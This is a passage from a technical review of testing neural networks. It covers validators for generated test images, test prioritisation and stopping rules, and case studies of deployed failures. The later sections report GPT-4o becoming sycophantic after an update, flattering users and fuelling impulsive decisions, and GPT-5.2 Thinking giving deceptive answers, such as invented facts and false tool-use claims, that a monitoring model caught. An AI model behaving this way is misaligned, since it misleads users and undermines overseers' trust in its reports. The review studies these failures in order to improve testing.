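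Both validators compare an image's small-scale features with those of the training images. Every MNIST digit has a clean black background, so the validators treat a few grey specks as abnormal even though a person barely notices them. ImageNet has the opposite problem, because it contains so many colours and textures that an autoencoder trained on it can rebuild almost anything, including a meaningless patchwork.

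These results also affect the estimate of 42 per cent. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people had accepted, so Dola and colleagues probably overstated how many DLFuzz tests a person would call invalid. Generators do produce invalid tests, since people rejected nearly a fifth of the DeepXplore digits on which they agreed, but DAIV often rejected the wrong images.

### A validator trained on human judgements

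In *DEEPNAQQAL*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues tried to close this gap by using people's answers to train a validator, DeepNaqqal, which predicts whether people will call an image valid. It starts from an existing image classifier. They took the MNIST and SVHN images from Riccio and Tonella's study and made 480 new ImageNet images, which 96 people judged. They trained the validator on 70 per cent of the images and tested it on the rest.

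They compared it with DAIV, SelfOracle and DeepSVDD, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. They also tested LLaVA, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, three vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. Each was given one image and a written definition of validity, and classified the image as valid or invalid. The table shows how often each validator's results matched human judgments.

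| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| Accepting every image | 96.0% | 80.9% | about 94.7% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |

The row for accepting every image does not represent a validator from the study. Its first two figures come from the earlier human judgements, in which people accepted 459 of the 478 MNIST images and 296 of the 366 house numbers on which they agreed. The ImageNet figure is an estimate that assumes DAIV accepted every ImageNet image, as it did in Riccio and Tonella's study. Its score here would then equal the share of valid images.

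DeepNaqqal is the only validator that clearly does better than accepting every test. It cuts the share of wrong verdicts by 2 percentage points on MNIST, by 5 on SVHN (from 19.1 to 14.1 per cent), and probably by less than 2 on ImageNet.

A validator's usefulness depends on which kind of mistake it makes, as well as on its agreement rate. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images of house numbers, of which 809 are valid and 191 invalid. A validator with DeepNaqqal's agreement rate makes 141 mistakes. If it wrongly rejects 141 valid images, the tester is left with 668 good tests and nothing to clean up. If it wrongly accepts 141 invalid images, it removes only 50 of the 191, and a person must still find the other 141. The first validator is much more helpful, since a computer can easily make another 141 images.

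For the same reason, GPT-5.1 could still be useful even though it scored lower than accepting every image would, provided that most of its mistakes are rejections of valid images. On the DLFuzz digits, all of them were. People had judged all 99 digits valid, and GPT-5.1 agreed on only 26 per cent, so it must have rejected about 73, perhaps because it treated the noise as a defect. A different prompt or a newer model might do better, though Maryam and colleagues found in preliminary tests that showing the models labelled examples made their judgements worse.

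A more basic limitation of DeepNaqqal is that it needs human labels for images like those it will judge. Maryam and colleagues tested this by training it on all the generators except one and evaluating it on the one left out. Average agreement was 96.0 per cent on MNIST and 81.9 per cent on SVHN, within about a percentage point of the agreement from accepting every image. On ImageNet it was 92.9 per cent, slightly below DAIV's. A team with a new generator would therefore need people to judge some of its images before DeepNaqqal could be of much help in filtering the rest.

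Maryam and colleagues also report that DeepNaqqal remains effective with much less training data. With about 30 labelled images, a tenth of the usual amount, agreement fell by only 1.4 points on MNIST and 3.3 on SVHN. However, the resulting agreement, about 97 per cent on MNIST and 83 per cent on SVHN, is again close to what a tester would get by accepting every image. Because so few of the images are invalid, a validator can score well while learning very little about the invalid ones.

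None of these validators checks whether the label has changed. Even a perfect one would have passed the 61 readable Sinvad house numbers that people did not confirm as 5s. A program would have to read the digit to catch those, which is the task of the network under test.

### Keeping generated images closer to the average

Newer generators try to avoid the problem by producing better images. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied truncation, which pulls a latent vector towards the average of all the vectors:

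*w*′ = *w̄* + *ψ*(*w* − *w̄*).

Here *w* is the original vector, *w̄* is the average and *ψ* is a setting between 0 and 1. If one number in the vector is 4 and its average is 1, a *ψ* of 0.6 changes it to 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8. Images near the average tend to look more typical but also more alike.

Mimicry generates images using truncation and mixes the latent vector of one class with that of another. It searches for the smallest amount of mixing that changes the network's answer. The resulting image is close to the point where, say, a 5 becomes a 6, so people may well be unsure about it too.

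For each setting, two assessors looked at 25 images that had already passed an automatic screen. They did not know which setting had produced an image, and they judged whether it was a valid example of its source class. This single question covers both validity and label preservation. The assessors settled disagreements by discussion.

The human checkers accepted only 11 of the 25 MNIST images without truncation, but 20 with truncation at *ψ* = 0.6. This difference is unlikely to be chance, although 0.6 was the best of several settings. For the small photographs in CIFAR-10, the number rose from 13 to 17, which could easily be chance. For the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST, the checkers already accepted 23 without truncation. Truncation also made the accepted MNIST images about a fifth less varied, on a measure of how different images look to people.

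Merabishvili and colleagues also tried an adaptive version that chooses *ψ* separately for each starting vector. On MNIST, it needed 161 starting vectors, compared with 455 when *ψ* was fixed at 0.6. Assessors checked 25 images from each version and accepted 15 from the adaptive version and 20 from the fixed one. The adaptive version therefore saved computing time but required slightly more human checking per accepted test, although they describe the drop in starting vectors as a reduction in human effort.

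CIT4DNN, another generator that Merabishvili and colleagues cite, applies combinatorial testing to latent space, so it covers combinations of latent values rather than of conditions such as fog and darkness. This avoids the main weakness of a tester's list, which is that someone has to think of the factors in advance. But the numbers in a latent vector rarely have an obvious meaning, so someone has to look at the generated images to find out what the tests contain.

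### Tests from diffusion models

Diffusion models make more realistic pictures than older generative models. They start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) introduced HyNeA, a test generator that uses a diffusion model. HyNeA first generates a picture of, for example, a pizza. It then trains a small additional network to alter the picture until the network under test gives a chosen wrong answer, while keeping the pixels close to those of the first picture.

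HyNeA does not need a seed labelled by a person. When asked for a picture of a pizza, it uses "pizza" as the expected output and keeps the first picture only if the network under test classifies it as a pizza. The network therefore helps to decide the expected output for its own test. If it classifies the picture as a pizza when a person would not, the test starts with a wrong label.

To check the results, Weissl and colleagues showed people images from HyNeA, Mimicry and GIFTbench, a generator that alters the latent vectors of a diffusion model. The participants rated how realistic each image looked and said whether it still showed the original class.

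| Generator | Original class still present | Realism, from 0 to 1 | Judged "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 78.7% | 0.75 | 2.5% |
| GIFTbench | 46.3% | 0.44 | 7.5% |
| Mimicry | 28.7% | 0.39 | 7.5% |

HyNeA made the network under test change its answer every time, so on these figures about one in five of its apparent failures was not confirmed. This is a large improvement over Mimicry, but the study was small. Twenty people gave usable answers, in two groups that saw different images. The comparison covers 20 images from HyNeA, 20 from Mimicry and only 4 from GIFTbench. Agreement between the raters was 0.34, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

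The wording of the question may also make the result look better than it is. The ten classes include both "cock" and "hen". If a picture of a hen changes so that it shows both birds, people will correctly say that a hen is present, but a network that answers "cock" is not clearly wrong.

Weissl and colleagues asked people only about the ImageNet pictures. For faces and street scenes, they used FID, an automatic score that compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. When they varied one of HyNeA's settings, FID correlated closely with people's ratings of realism (rank correlation 0.82). But FID describes a whole set of images, so a tester cannot use it to check whether a particular street scene still contains the cyclist it should.

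### How much checking remains

Generators remove most of the work of finding inputs, such as photographing house numbers, drawing unusual 5s or thinking of new sentences. They report only apparent failures, so people also don't have to examine the many inputs that a good network handles correctly.

People have to do much the same work as before to check those apparent failures. The assessors who checked Riccio and Tonella's digits had to choose one of ten labels or reject the image, which is digit labelling with one extra option. If *k* people look at each image and confirm a share *y* of the images as failures, each confirmed failure takes *k*/*y* judgements. The table applies this formula to some of the results, assuming two people per image and five seconds per judgement, the time Northcutt and colleagues allowed in their audit of test labels.

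| Images | Confirmed failures in 100 | Judgements per confirmed failure | Time per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz, MNIST | 98 | 2 | 10 seconds |
| Feature Perturbations, MNIST | 50 | 4 | 20 seconds |
| DeepXplore, SVHN | 41 | 5 | 24 seconds |
| Sinvad, SVHN | 6 | 33 | 2.8 minutes |
| DeepJanus, SVHN | 4 | 50 | 4.2 minutes |

Even the worst of these is affordable, because almost anyone can read a digit in a few seconds. Weissl and colleagues paid about $2 for a survey of 23 pictures, or 9 cents for each picture a person looked at. Expert work would cost far more. One GDPval grading takes 109 minutes, so if a generator of professional tasks had the same yield as Sinvad on house numbers, each confirmed failure would take about 60 hours of expert time. Generated tests therefore reduce human work most on tasks where labels were already cheap, unless the generator reliably preserves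 labels or a metamorphic relation can replace the expert.

A tester can reduce the work by checking only a sample. If she looks at 100 of 10,000 generated images and confirms 40 failures, she can estimate that between about 30 and 50 per cent of the whole set are real failures. This is enough to decide whether the generator is worth using, but she still does not know which of the other 9,900 images are real failures. She would need to know that before using them to retrain the network or comparing two networks by their number of failures.

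People still have to decide which changes to an input should preserve its label, define what counts as a valid test, and supply the judgements that train validators such as DeepNaqqal. These tasks take far less time than labelling every image, but a single mistake can affect thousands of tests.

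## Experiments on labelling fewer test inputs

Generators can produce far more inputs than people can check, and a system in daily use constantly receives new photographs or files. Its owners might have 10,000 unlabelled inputs but only enough money to label 200. Test selection means choosing which 200 to label. Test prioritisation means ranking all 10,000 so that people can label from the top until the money runs out.

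### Finding failures and estimating how common they are

A tester may want to find as many failures as possible or to know how often the network fails. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate objectives in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. A set of inputs that is good for finding failures can be very misleading about the failure rate.

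Suppose a network misclassifies 500 of 10,000 images, or 5 per cent. Its predictions are low-confidence for 1,000 images, of which it gets 400 wrong, and high-confidence for the other 9,000, of which it gets 100 wrong. A tester who labels 200 images from the low-confidence group will find about 80 failures. If she reports the share of failures in her set as the network's failure rate, her estimate will be 40 per cent, eight times the true figure.

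She can avoid this by selecting at random with known odds. Let *N* be the number of inputs, π*ᵢ* the probability that input *i* enters her sample, and *yᵢ* equal to 1 if the network is wrong on it and 0 if it is right. Her estimate of the failure rate is

(1/*N*) Σ *yᵢ* / π*ᵢ*,

where the sum runs over the inputs she labels. An input with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts ten times if she draws it and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once, as it should.

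If she draws 100 images from each group, a low-confidence image has a 1 in 10 chance of being selected and a high-confidence one has a 1 in 90 chance. If she finds 40 failures in the first group and one in the second, her estimate of the failure rate is (40 × 10 + 1 × 90) / 10,000, or 4.9 per cent. This is the same correction as multiplying the failure rate in each driving situation by that situation's share of use.

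| Choice of 200 images | Failures found, on average | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All from the unsure group | 80 | 40%, with no way to correct it |
| 100 from each group, weighted | 41 | 5%, typically off by 1 point |
| At random from all 10,000 | 10 | 5%, typically off by 1.5 points |

In this example, the mixed sample finds four times as many failures as the random one and gives a better estimate. But the estimate depends heavily on a few confident failures. About a third of the time, the 100 confident images would include no failures, and the estimate would be near 4 per cent.

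If a tester labels only the inputs at the top of a ranked list, weighting cannot correct her estimate of the failure rate. The lower-ranked inputs have no chance of selection, so nothing in her sample represents them. To estimate the rate, she also has to label some inputs drawn at random from further down the list.

### How DeepGini ranks inputs

A classifier gives each class a probability, and Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, use these probabilities to guess which outputs are wrong. Their score for an input is

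ξ = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *pₙ*²),

where *p*₁ to *pₙ* are the probabilities of the *n* classes. It equals the chance that two classes drawn at random, with these probabilities, would differ. People label the inputs with the highest scores first.

If a network gives an input probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for two classes, the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, the highest possible with two classes. If it gives another input 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. The first input therefore comes earlier in the list. The network has to run on every input before anyone can rank them, but this is fast. Feng and colleagues ranked 10,000 handwritten digits in less than half a second.

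They measured the quality of a ranking by how early the errors appear in it. If *k* of *n* inputs are errors, and *o*₁ to *oₖ* are their positions in the list, the score is

APFD = 1 − (*o*₁ + … + *oₖ*)/(*kn*) + 1/(2*n*).

APFD stands for "average percentage of fault detection". With ten inputs and two errors, the score is 0.85 if the errors are ranked first and third, and 0.10 if they are ranked ninth and tenth. A random order scores about 0.5. Feng and colleagues rescaled the result so that the best possible order scores 1 and the worst scores 0. On one digit network, DeepGini scored 0.984, while rankings based on different kinds of coverage scored between 0.023 and 0.658.

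Confident errors come last in such a list. Suppose the network that mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car gives "car" a probability of 0.99 and "face" 0.01. The score is about 0.02, the same as for a car that the network identifies correctly with equal confidence. The two images therefore rank equally low, and a tester with a small budget will label neither.

Errors that a network makes with high confidence may be the most important to find. A system that refers only its doubtful cases to a person will act on these errors without any check. A network that relies on a misleading clue, such as ink marks around skin lesions, may be confidently wrong whenever the clue is present.

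### A simpler score does as well

In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) repeated the comparison with their own code and added several other ranking methods. The simplest ranks inputs by 1 minus the network's highest class probability. They ran each experiment on 100 separately trained networks because chance in training can change the results. They used 32,200 networks in total, counting retrained versions.

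The experiments tested each method on ordinary inputs and on a set that also contained damaged ones, such as blurred images or film reviews with typing errors. The table gives the APFD scores as percentages.

| Dataset | DeepGini, ordinary | Simplest score, ordinary | DeepGini, with damaged inputs | Simplest score, with damaged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.2 | 98.2 | 87.8 | 88.1 |
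| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 86.4 | 86.4 | 72.4 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 70.9 | 70.8 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| IMDB film reviews | 73.5 | 73.5 | 68.9 | 68.9 |

Weiss and Tonella confirmed that DeepGini beats neuron coverage, which often ranked inputs no better than chance. But they found no statistically significant difference between DeepGini and the simplest score. The two must rank the film reviews in the same order, because with only two classes DeepGini's score is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of either class, and this rises and falls with the simpler score.

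The replication also casts doubt on one of Feng and colleagues' lowest scores. They reported 0.023 for a ranking based on the most active neuron in each layer, which means nearly all the errors were at the end of the list. An uninformative ranking should score about 0.5, and Weiss and Tonella got 0.50 for the same measure on their digit networks.

Scores for different datasets are not directly comparable, because when errors are common, they fill more of the list and lower even a perfect order's score. The CIFAR-10 networks were wrong on about 31 per cent of the photographs, so a perfect order would score only about 85 per cent. For digits, the lower maximum score explains only about three points of the ten-point drop, so damaged digits seem harder to rank.

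Feng and colleagues had tested DeepGini on adversarial examples instead of damaged inputs, and it scored above 98 per cent. Weiss and Tonella consider that test unfair because most attacks change an input only until the network's prediction changes. This leaves the network with low confidence, which an uncertainty score easily detects. Blur and typing errors are not adjusted to the network's prediction in this way.

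### Many failures may have few causes

Weiss and Tonella count every wrong output as a separate fault, so 80 digits misread for the same reason count as 80 faults. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) therefore selects test inputs for variety as well as uncertainty.

DeepGD scores whole sets of images on their average DeepGini value and their geometric diversity, which measures how much the images' features differ. It starts with 700 random sets of the required size and improves them over 300 rounds. In each round, it combines the most uncertain images from pairs of sets and replaces a few images that are both low in uncertainty and similar to others in their set. Finally, it picks a set with a good balance between the two scores.

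Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted each group of similar failures as one fault, as in their earlier study of test diversity. The detection rate of a labelled set *S* is

(faults that *S* reveals) / min(size of *S*, total number of faults).

The denominator is the smaller of the number of labelled images and the total number of fault groups, because ten images cannot reveal more than ten faults. For example, if there are four groups, and three labelled images include only two failures, both from the same group, those failures count as one fault and the rate is one third.

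The table gives average detection rates, calculated from their results for six combinations of network and dataset.

| Method | 100 labels | 300 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGD | 47% | 58% | 72% |
| Simplest uncertainty score | 44% | 56% | 70% |
| DeepGini | 42% | 54% | 68% |
| Random choice | 12% | 21% | 31% |

Most of the gain over random choice comes from choosing inputs the network is uncertain about. With 100 labels, DeepGD revealed about three more faults on average than the simplest uncertainty score. Aghababaeyan and colleagues recommend DeepGD mainly because it was best or joint best in all 18 comparisons, while the runner-up varied. For example, in one digit-recognition network with 300 labels, DeepGD found 54 per cent of the faults and DeepGini found 44 per cent.

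DeepGD's small lead may partly come from how it was measured. DeepGD judges variety using features from the image classifier VGG-16, and the researchers grouped the failures using features from the same classifier. A method that spreads its choices across those features will tend to find failures in more of the groups. The researchers also deliberately undertrained some of the networks to leave room for improvement, so errors were more common than in a finished product. One digit-recognition network classified only 88 per cent of its images correctly.

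Zhang and colleagues checked whether such groups correspond to separate causes by applying the earlier study's retraining test to digit images, road scenes, Android apps and film reviews. For three random groups from each type of data, they measured how much retraining on part of the group raised accuracy on the rest of it and on the other groups.

| Inputs | Gain on the same group | Gain on other groups |
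|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 67 points | 21 points |
| Road scenes | 87 points | 19 points |
| Android apps | 81 points | 32 points |
| Film reviews | 79 points | 16 points |

They conclude that each group represents a distinct fault, but the evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. Retraining on any collection of similar images would probably help most with other images like them, whether or not the errors had a single cause. The gains on other groups also suggest that the causes overlap. The groups are still useful to developers because they show which failures the same new training data is likely to fix.

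The number of groups depends on how the researchers describe and cluster the inputs. For film reviews, Zhang and colleagues compared three language models as sources of features, and the quality of the resulting groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.92 on a scale from −1 to 1. Researchers who claim that one method finds more faults than another should therefore explain how they grouped the inputs.

### Results when the data change

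A network's failure rate can change quickly after release. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, one malware detector correctly classified 99.2 per cent of Android apps from 2017. They also tested it on mixtures of half those apps and half newer ones. The results imply that it was about 93 per cent accurate on apps from 2018 and 2019, an error rate more than eight times as high. The same calculation gives an accuracy of about 70 per cent on apps from a different collection.

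Zhang and colleagues compared 15 selection methods, including random choice, with budgets of 50 to 200 labels. They used newer apps, inputs from other collections, damaged inputs, adversarial examples and sets with a different mix of classes, such as one in which 80 per cent of the apps were malware. They found no clear change in the methods' performance across these kinds of data. The methods' rankings were also largely stable across budgets, both for finding failures and for estimating accuracy.

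Methods that select varied inputs estimated accuracy better than methods designed to do so. Zhang and colleagues recommend them, but this advice needs some care because their estimate is the network's accuracy on the selected inputs, with no weights to correct for uneven selection. This puts methods that look for failures at a disadvantage. A varied set may give an accurate estimate, but without known selection probabilities a tester cannot calculate how far off it might be. A weighted random sample is the safer basis for a claim about reliability.

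### When to stop labelling

These experiments all fix the number of labels in advance. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStop*, propose a rule for deciding when another label is no longer worth its price. Let *c* be the cost of a label, *v* the value of finding a failure, and *p* the probability that the next label reveals one. Another label is worth buying while *pv* is greater than *c*, so the tester should stop when *p* falls below

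τ = *c*/*v*.

If a label costs $2 and finding a failure is worth $50, the tester breaks even when 4 per cent of labelled inputs are failures, because 25 labels cost $50 and, at that rate, reveal one failure on average.

The rule relies on failures becoming rarer as labelling continues, which is roughly true if people follow DeepGini's order. AdaStop estimates *p* as the share of failures among the latest 20 labels. With a threshold of 5 per cent, labelling 9 to 31 per cent of the images revealed 65 to 84 per cent of the failures. These results come from three image datasets and mostly from fairly accurate networks. For a network that was only about 70 per cent accurate, the rule required labels for 65 per cent of the images.

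The table compares stopping rules for one CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 1,196 of 10,000 photographs. Shen and colleagues set the cost of a label at 1 and the value of a failure at 20. Net value is the total value minus the total cost.

| Stopping rule | Labels | Failures found | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaStop, 5% threshold | 2,348 | 945 | 16,552 |
| 50 correct outputs in a row | 3,288 | 1,078 | 18,272 |
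| 100 correct outputs in a row | 5,605 | 1,181 | 18,015 |
| Label everything | 10,000 | 1,196 | 13,920 |

AdaStop did better than labelling every input, but it stopped too early by its own standard, which treated labelling as worthwhile while the failure rate was above 5 per cent. The next 940 labels would have revealed 133 more failures, a rate of 14 per cent.

Shen and colleagues found that thresholds from 1 to 5 per cent stopped labelling at the same point, probably because the window was only 20 labels long. One failure in 20 is already 5 per cent, so with any threshold above zero and up to 5 per cent, labelling stops after 20 correct outputs in a row. They attribute the result to sharp drops in the failure rate, but the window size is enough to explain it. A tester who values a failure at $50 would stop at the same label as one who values it at $200, though the second should continue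 for much longer.

Twenty correct outputs are also weak evidence, because under the zero-failure rule they exclude only failure rates above about 14 per cent. AdaStop repeats the check after every label, so a lucky run has many chances to occur. If a network is wrong on 12 per cent of inputs and people label them in random order, the average wait for 20 correct outputs in a row is only about 100 labels. When Shen and colleagues tried random order on this network, AdaStop ended labelling after an average of 1.1 per cent of the images, or about 110.

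A longer run is an easy improvement, but it requires more labels. The rule of 50 correct outputs needed 940 extra labels, which takes little time for photographs but more than 300 hours for executable files at 20 minutes each.

The formula also gives every failure the same value. If many failures share a cause, the later ones are worth less and the tester should stop sooner. If confident errors do more harm, she should keep labelling longer, because the network was relatively confident about the 251 failures that AdaStop left unlabelled.

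### Inputs that nobody has collected

These methods select from existing inputs, which Guo and colleagues describe as a potentially large unlabelled collection, so they can only reveal failures that the collection contains. If a company's recordings include no snow at dusk, DeepGini will prioritise the scenes from other conditions that the network is least certain about. AdaStop may then stop because those scenes no longer produce failures, and the tester will still not know how the network handles snow at dusk.

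Weiss and Tonella expect ranking to be especially useful for inputs that a system records while in use. This set of inputs grows every day and will eventually include rare situations, but only after the system has had to handle them.

Generated inputs could fill some of the gaps earlier, but a network may be least sure about an image of grey noise or a digit halfway between a 5 and a 6. Ranking by uncertainty could therefore put invalid and ambiguous images first, and people would use much of the labelling budget rejecting them.

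This problem is milder with real photographs. An image that confuses a network, such as a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog, will often confuse people too. The images at the top of the list may therefore take longer than average to label and be mislabelled more often. These experiments could not measure either effect, because they used datasets that already had labels and counted each label as one unit of the budget.

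## Failures in deployed systems that the tests had not shown

People outside a company rarely learn how it tested a network before release. But after a serious failure, investigators or the company itself sometimes publish an account of what went wrong. A good account shows whether a test was missing, or whether someone raised a concern and the company went ahead anyway. Only a missing test directly supports Pei and colleagues' complaint about coverage.

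Accounts of these failures can show that the tests had a gap, but not how common gaps are. Companies cannot report failures that nobody noticed, and a test that stops a bad release leaves no incident to investigate. For example, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year when it explained why it had withdrawn one of them. The rate at which its tests fail cannot be calculated from these figures, because other updates may have had unnoticed faults and OpenAI does not say how many candidates its tests stopped. Hindsight also makes the missing test look obvious, so it matters whether anyone knew of the danger beforehand.

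### The Tesla and Google crashes of 2016

Pei and colleagues open their paper with two crashes. A Google self-driving car hit a bus because it had predicted that the bus would yield. A Tesla hit a trailer that Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, had failed to recognise against a bright sky. Pei and colleagues say, without citing a source, that these cases "were not part of Google's or Tesla's test set".

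The claim about Google remains unconfirmed. Pei and colleagues describe the fault as a wrong prediction by the car about the bus's behaviour, and a labelled photograph of a bus would not have revealed such a fault. A tester would have needed a scenario in which the bus keeps moving and the expected output is for the car to give way.

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 miles per hour. The car hit the side of the semitrailer without braking or warning its driver, who died. NHTSA (2017), the US federal road-safety regulator, looked for defects in the car's automatic braking and Autopilot, while NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) examines the crash as a whole.

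Engineers had known about this danger for years. By 2011, an NHTSA-sponsored project had developed a track test in which a vehicle crosses the car's path, and no braking system in the project could respond to it reliably. The systems usually recognised the crossing vehicle very late or not at all. The project left such crashes out of its scope, partly because systems that braked for them might also brake when there was no danger. NHTSA later asked a dozen manufacturers and several major suppliers about their systems up to the 2016 models, and none said it had designed them to brake for crossing vehicles. After the crash, NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes with an artificial vehicle crossing in front of them, and neither responded effectively.

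These findings do not show what Tesla's own test set contained. Pei and colleagues could be right about its contents, since a manufacturer has little reason to keep testing for something its system is not meant to do. But the crash is a poor example of a rare case that nobody thought of, because a crossing-path test would have confirmed a limit the industry already knew about.

NHTSA's account also makes the white trailer and bright sky seem less important. The camera's classifier relied on a large dataset of vehicles seen from behind, which did not include the side of a trailer as a target. The radar targeted vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the brakes engaged automatically only if the camera and radar data agreed. A dark trailer might well have led to the same result. Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* reports a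 similar NTSB finding, that the control system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck".

NHTSA found no defect, but added that closing the investigation did not prove there was none. It calculated that the car driver should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds before the crash. NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to the car driver's inattention, caused by overreliance on the automation. It also criticised Autopilot's design for letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. Tesla had intended the steering function for highways with a central divider, but drivers could switch it on anywhere. No set of labelled images would have exposed this problem, because it concerns what people do when a car appears to drive itself.

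### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before release.

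| Check | What it covered | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of tasks on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality | Results generally looked good |
| User trial | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Impressions of experienced staff after talking to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
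| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process | No result |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related behaviour, such as emotional reliance on the model, but none of this work had become part of its pre-release checks. CheckList's list of capabilities helped people think of new tests, but OpenAI had already thought of this one and needed to add it to its checks.

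The user trial had a more basic flaw, because it judged the update by the same kind of feedback used to train it. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. OpenAI acknowledges that people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. If people rate flattery highly, training encourages it and the trial counts it as an improvement. A larger trial would have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. The problem resembles a labelling mistake that appears in both the training and test data.

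OpenAI had tested the changes in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy by weakening the main training signal that had held it in check.

The expert testers came closest to catching the fault. Willison (2025), who writes a software blog, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over these testers. OpenAI agrees that releasing the update was the wrong decision. But the testers' warning was vague. They did not explicitly raise sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI does not say how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine. If they have doubts about most updates, stopping whenever a model feels wrong would block many good releases.

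This case fits poorly with the view that manual testing is the weak part of the process. The only warning came from experienced testers who had unscripted conversations with the model, while the larger and more systematic measurements were all favorable. But the testers could not say how often the model behaved badly or compare it with the previous version on a common scale, which a dedicated test could have done.

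OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since committed to adding tests for sycophancy and to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative.

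### Anthropic's degraded responses

In August 2025, some users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to faults in the software that runs the models.

| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | From 4 September | Some ordinary requests went to servers configured for very long inputs |
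| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Some answers contained unlikely text, such as Thai characters in an English reply |
| Word selection | 25–26 August | 4 and 12 September | The system sometimes dropped the most probable next word |

Before such changes, Anthropic usually runs benchmarks, safety tests and performance measurements. Engineers also make spot checks and release the change to a small group first. These steps did not reveal the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so an affected answer could still pass.

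The routing fault at first affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. A fault of this size is hard to see in a benchmark score. If a model normally passes 80 per cent of tasks and a fault ruins 0.8 per cent of its answers, its score falls to about 79.4 per cent. On a random sample of 500 tasks, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a tester would need about 62,000 tasks for the old version and another 62,000 for the new one.

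Even a benchmark that large would miss a routing fault if its tasks went straight to a correctly configured server. The problem was therefore where the tests ran as much as what they contained. To catch such faults, Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the routing fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got many bad answers while others got none. Users' reports therefore seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

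A program could have served as the oracle for two of the faults. It can easily detect Thai characters in an English reply, and Anthropic has added a check for unexpected characters. The word-selection fault came from a shortcut for finding the most probable words on one type of chip. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor, so running it on both and comparing the outputs exposes the error without human labels.

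The comparison works only under the right conditions, though, because the shortcut failed only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. A repair made in December 2024 had also hidden the fault until engineers removed it in August, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. Catching these failures would have required closer checks of the surrounding software, so Pei and colleagues' complaint about the cost of labels has little bearing on them.

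### Tests built from real conversations

By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using real conversations to look for behaviour that its prepared tests might miss. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December with GPT-5.2, reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6 per cent of the traffic from a trial before release. OpenAI had used another model to check its reasoning for deception, such as invented facts or false claims about using a tool. OpenAI had run the same kind of trial for GPT-4o but relied on whether people liked the answers. The GPT-5.2 trial used a different oracle, which could count an answer as a failure even if people liked it.

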